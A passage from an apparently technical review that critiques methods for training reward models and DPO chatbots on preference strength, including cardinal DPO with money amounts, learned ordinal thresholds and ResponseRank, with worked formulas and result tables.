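On new pairs, score gaps from cardinal DPO predicted the annotators' amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than those from ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the two errors would have been similar if the amounts contained only noise or if choices already captured the strength of preference.

That argument fails because only one of the models was trained to minimise this error. Suppose the amounts were pure noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on squared error would learn to predict 0 for every pair, giving an average squared error of 1. A choice-trained model whose gaps had the same average and standard deviation as the amounts, but were unrelated to them, would have an average squared error of 2. The first model's error would be 50% lower even though there was nothing to learn. A fairer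 test would rescale both models' gaps to fit the amounts as well as possible, or compare how strongly each model's gaps correlate with the amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model because the amounts don't follow a logistic curve. But the model uses that curve to describe noise in judgements of a single pair, not how preference strengths vary between pairs, so the distribution of strengths across pairs can't refute it.

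#### Whether money means the same to everyone

Five dollars may be trivial to one annotator and a lot to another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes the effects of differences in wealth and in how freely people use large numbers. It can also remove real differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another.

The amounts must also be comparable across prompts. Annotators didn't write the medical questions and won't take the medicine, so they have to imagine what a correct dose is worth to somebody else. An annotator who doesn't know that a dose is dangerous will offer no more for the correct answer than for a better-written one. When several people judged the same small set of pairs, they agreed only about 67% of the time. Only one annotator judged each training pair, so such disagreements were not averaged out.

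#### Whether the resulting chatbots are better

In Whitfill and Slocum's first training experiment, two versions of a chatbot differed on only three prompts, so people could judge each version as a whole. For each prompt, annotators chose the response they preferred and gave an amount of money for that preference. They then said which version they preferred overall. Because the versions differed so little, ordinary DPO reduces to counting each version's wins across the three prompts, while cardinal DPO reduces to adding up the amounts of money.

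Cardinal DPO, which adds up the money, selected the preferred version in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO, which counts wins. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO got 44 right and ordinary DPO 16. These total more than 48, presumably because both methods count as right in the 12 cases where the annotator had no preference. Without those cases, cardinal DPO got 32 right and ordinary DPO 4.

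This is the best evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs, and it uses real human judgements. It may still overstate the benefit, because the same people gave the amounts and the overall verdict, and they could have reached the verdict by adding up the amounts they had just given. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results.

In the second experiment, a reward model, rather than people, judged the responses. Cardinal DPO received the exact gap between two responses' scores, while ordinary DPO received only the winner. The chatbot trained on the gaps earned 50% more reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. But the response with the higher score always won, so the choices had none of the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate gaps, and gave ordinary DPO almost no information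 about their size.

The third experiment trained Mistral-7B on the human data. The table shows how often each method scored the response annotators preferred above its rival, followed by the chatbots' win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by amount of money | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
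| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, cardinal DPO did no better overall, but did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. Less encouragingly, both methods were close to guessing on most of the tests. The style scores match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so that group may have been tiny.

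The results also depend heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, cardinal DPO scored 65.0% on all pairs and ordinary DPO scored 50.0%. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, well below chance. Kruzhilov (2026) explains why comparisons at a single β can mislead in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. β sets the scale of the preferences, but it also multiplies every correction to the chatbot, so changing it changes how fast the chatbot learns. In Kruzhilov's experiments with a fixed learning rate, the chatbot moved furthest from its starting point at an intermediate β and hardly moved when β was very small.

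The same problem affects comparisons between the two losses. At the start of training, a pair's correction is proportional to β/2 in ordinary DPO and to 2βw in cardinal DPO, so the cardinal correction is four times as large when the amount w is 1. Some training algorithms even out such differences, but the two methods may still have needed different learning rates. Some of cardinal DPO's advantage could therefore come from learning faster.

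Other data give less reason to expect a large gain. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train a chatbot on HelpSteer2-Preference in three ways. It scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard when the loss used only which response won, 52.6 when the loss included a margin based on preference strength, and 52.9 when the loss was multiplied by strength. Each score had a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

### Learning what "slightly better" means

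Developers who use strength labels usually decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate this from the data with *ordinal regression*, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap with some noise and picks a label according to where the perceived gap falls among a series of thresholds. They learn the thresholds together with the reward model.

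Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones below zero for the other response. A perceived gap between 0.5 and 1.5 then means "slightly better", one between 1.5 and 3 means "better", and anything above 3 means "much better". If s is the true gap, the chance of a label is the difference between two logistic functions. For "better", it is

P("better") = σ(3 − s) − σ(1.5 − s)

For a true gap of 2, this gives 35%. The chance of "much better" is 27%, of "slightly better" 20%, of no clear difference 11%, and of preferring the other response 8%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the annotator gave.

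This avoids arbitrary margins, but the unit is still judgement noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The method also has a similar problem when the data are too consistent. If every gap falls between the right thresholds, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty for large thresholds.

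They trained three small language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The accuracies below are averages of their twelve overall results for each method.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, the same in both directions | 71.1% |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 69.4% |
| Fixed margins | 69.1% |
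| Learned thresholds, with a penalty for each one on the wrong side of the gap | 68.0% |
| Learned thresholds, different in each direction | 67.6% |
| Labels converted into fixed win rates | 66.8% |

The version with matching thresholds had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve tests. The other two versions did worse on average than multiplying the loss by the preference strength, so learning the thresholds does not guarantee a better reward model. Requiring "much better" to mean the same whichever response comes first seems to have mattered as much as learning the thresholds.

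Afsharrad and colleagues instead emphasise that their method made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (282 against 433), and that its average error was 87% smaller. The difference in error size is hard to interpret because the two models use different scales. Dividing all of the Bradley–Terry model's scores by 7.6 would shrink its average error just as much without changing any rankings. To show that the errors were milder, Afsharrad and colleagues would need to compare the size of each model's errors with the score gaps on the pairs it ranked correctly.

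The method did learn something about preference strength. On new pairs, it predicted the annotators' label exactly 29.7% of the time and to within one step 72.5% of the time. The other reward models, with thresholds fitted after training, were within one step less than half the time. Predicting "no preference" for every pair would be within one step about 55% of the time, because about that share of the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference are "no preference" or a slight preference.

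However, the improvement in accuracy may not have come from the fine distinctions between labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one step, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. If labels that are all wrong by one step train a model that is about as accurate, the exact strength of each preference can't have done much to help the model pick the better response.

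### Ranking comparisons by strength

Thresholds and margins both assume that "slightly better" means the same thing to every annotator. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by using only the order of preference strengths within a group of comparisons, such as those from a single annotator. If an annotator calls one preference clear and another slight, the reward model learns that the gap between the two responses' scores should be larger for the first pair, but not how much larger.

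Each group becomes a ranking from the strongest preference to the weakest, with an artificial item that has a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. If the reward gaps for two comparisons are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the ranking 1, 2, zero is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The first fraction is the chance that comparison 1 ranks first, and the second is the chance that comparison 2 then beats zero. Training increases their product, which pushes both gaps above zero and tends to make s₁ larger than s₂. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to e^s / (e^s + 1), the Bradley–Terry model.

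People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so Kaufmann and colleagues also tried inferring preference strength from response times instead of asking annotators about it. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, their method matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. They then tested three sources of information about preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. Each figure comes from 30 training runs.

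| Source of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, could be chance (p = 0.41) |
| Response time | No useful signal |

Response times may have failed because annotators also had to explain their choices and judge separate qualities, which made the time a poor measure of how hard the choice was. Stated strength had only two levels, so many of an annotator's comparisons could not be ranked against each other.

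Agreement among annotators is the win rate within a pair, the same information that Thurstone used to measure distance. In this experiment, it was more useful than asking people how strong their preferences were. With it, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's final result using about 30% fewer pairs. But it requires several judgements of every pair, and most training datasets have only one. A developer who can afford 40,000 judgements could collect one for each of 40,000 pairs or four for each of 10,000, but the experiment did not compare these options.

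The gain may also come from more accurate labels rather than from the reward model learning better distances. When all four annotators agree, the label is more likely to be right, so a method that gives such pairs more influence will make fewer mistakes about the winner. Annotators can also agree unanimously on both the misspelling and the dangerous dose, so agreement doesn't measure how much better one response is than the other.
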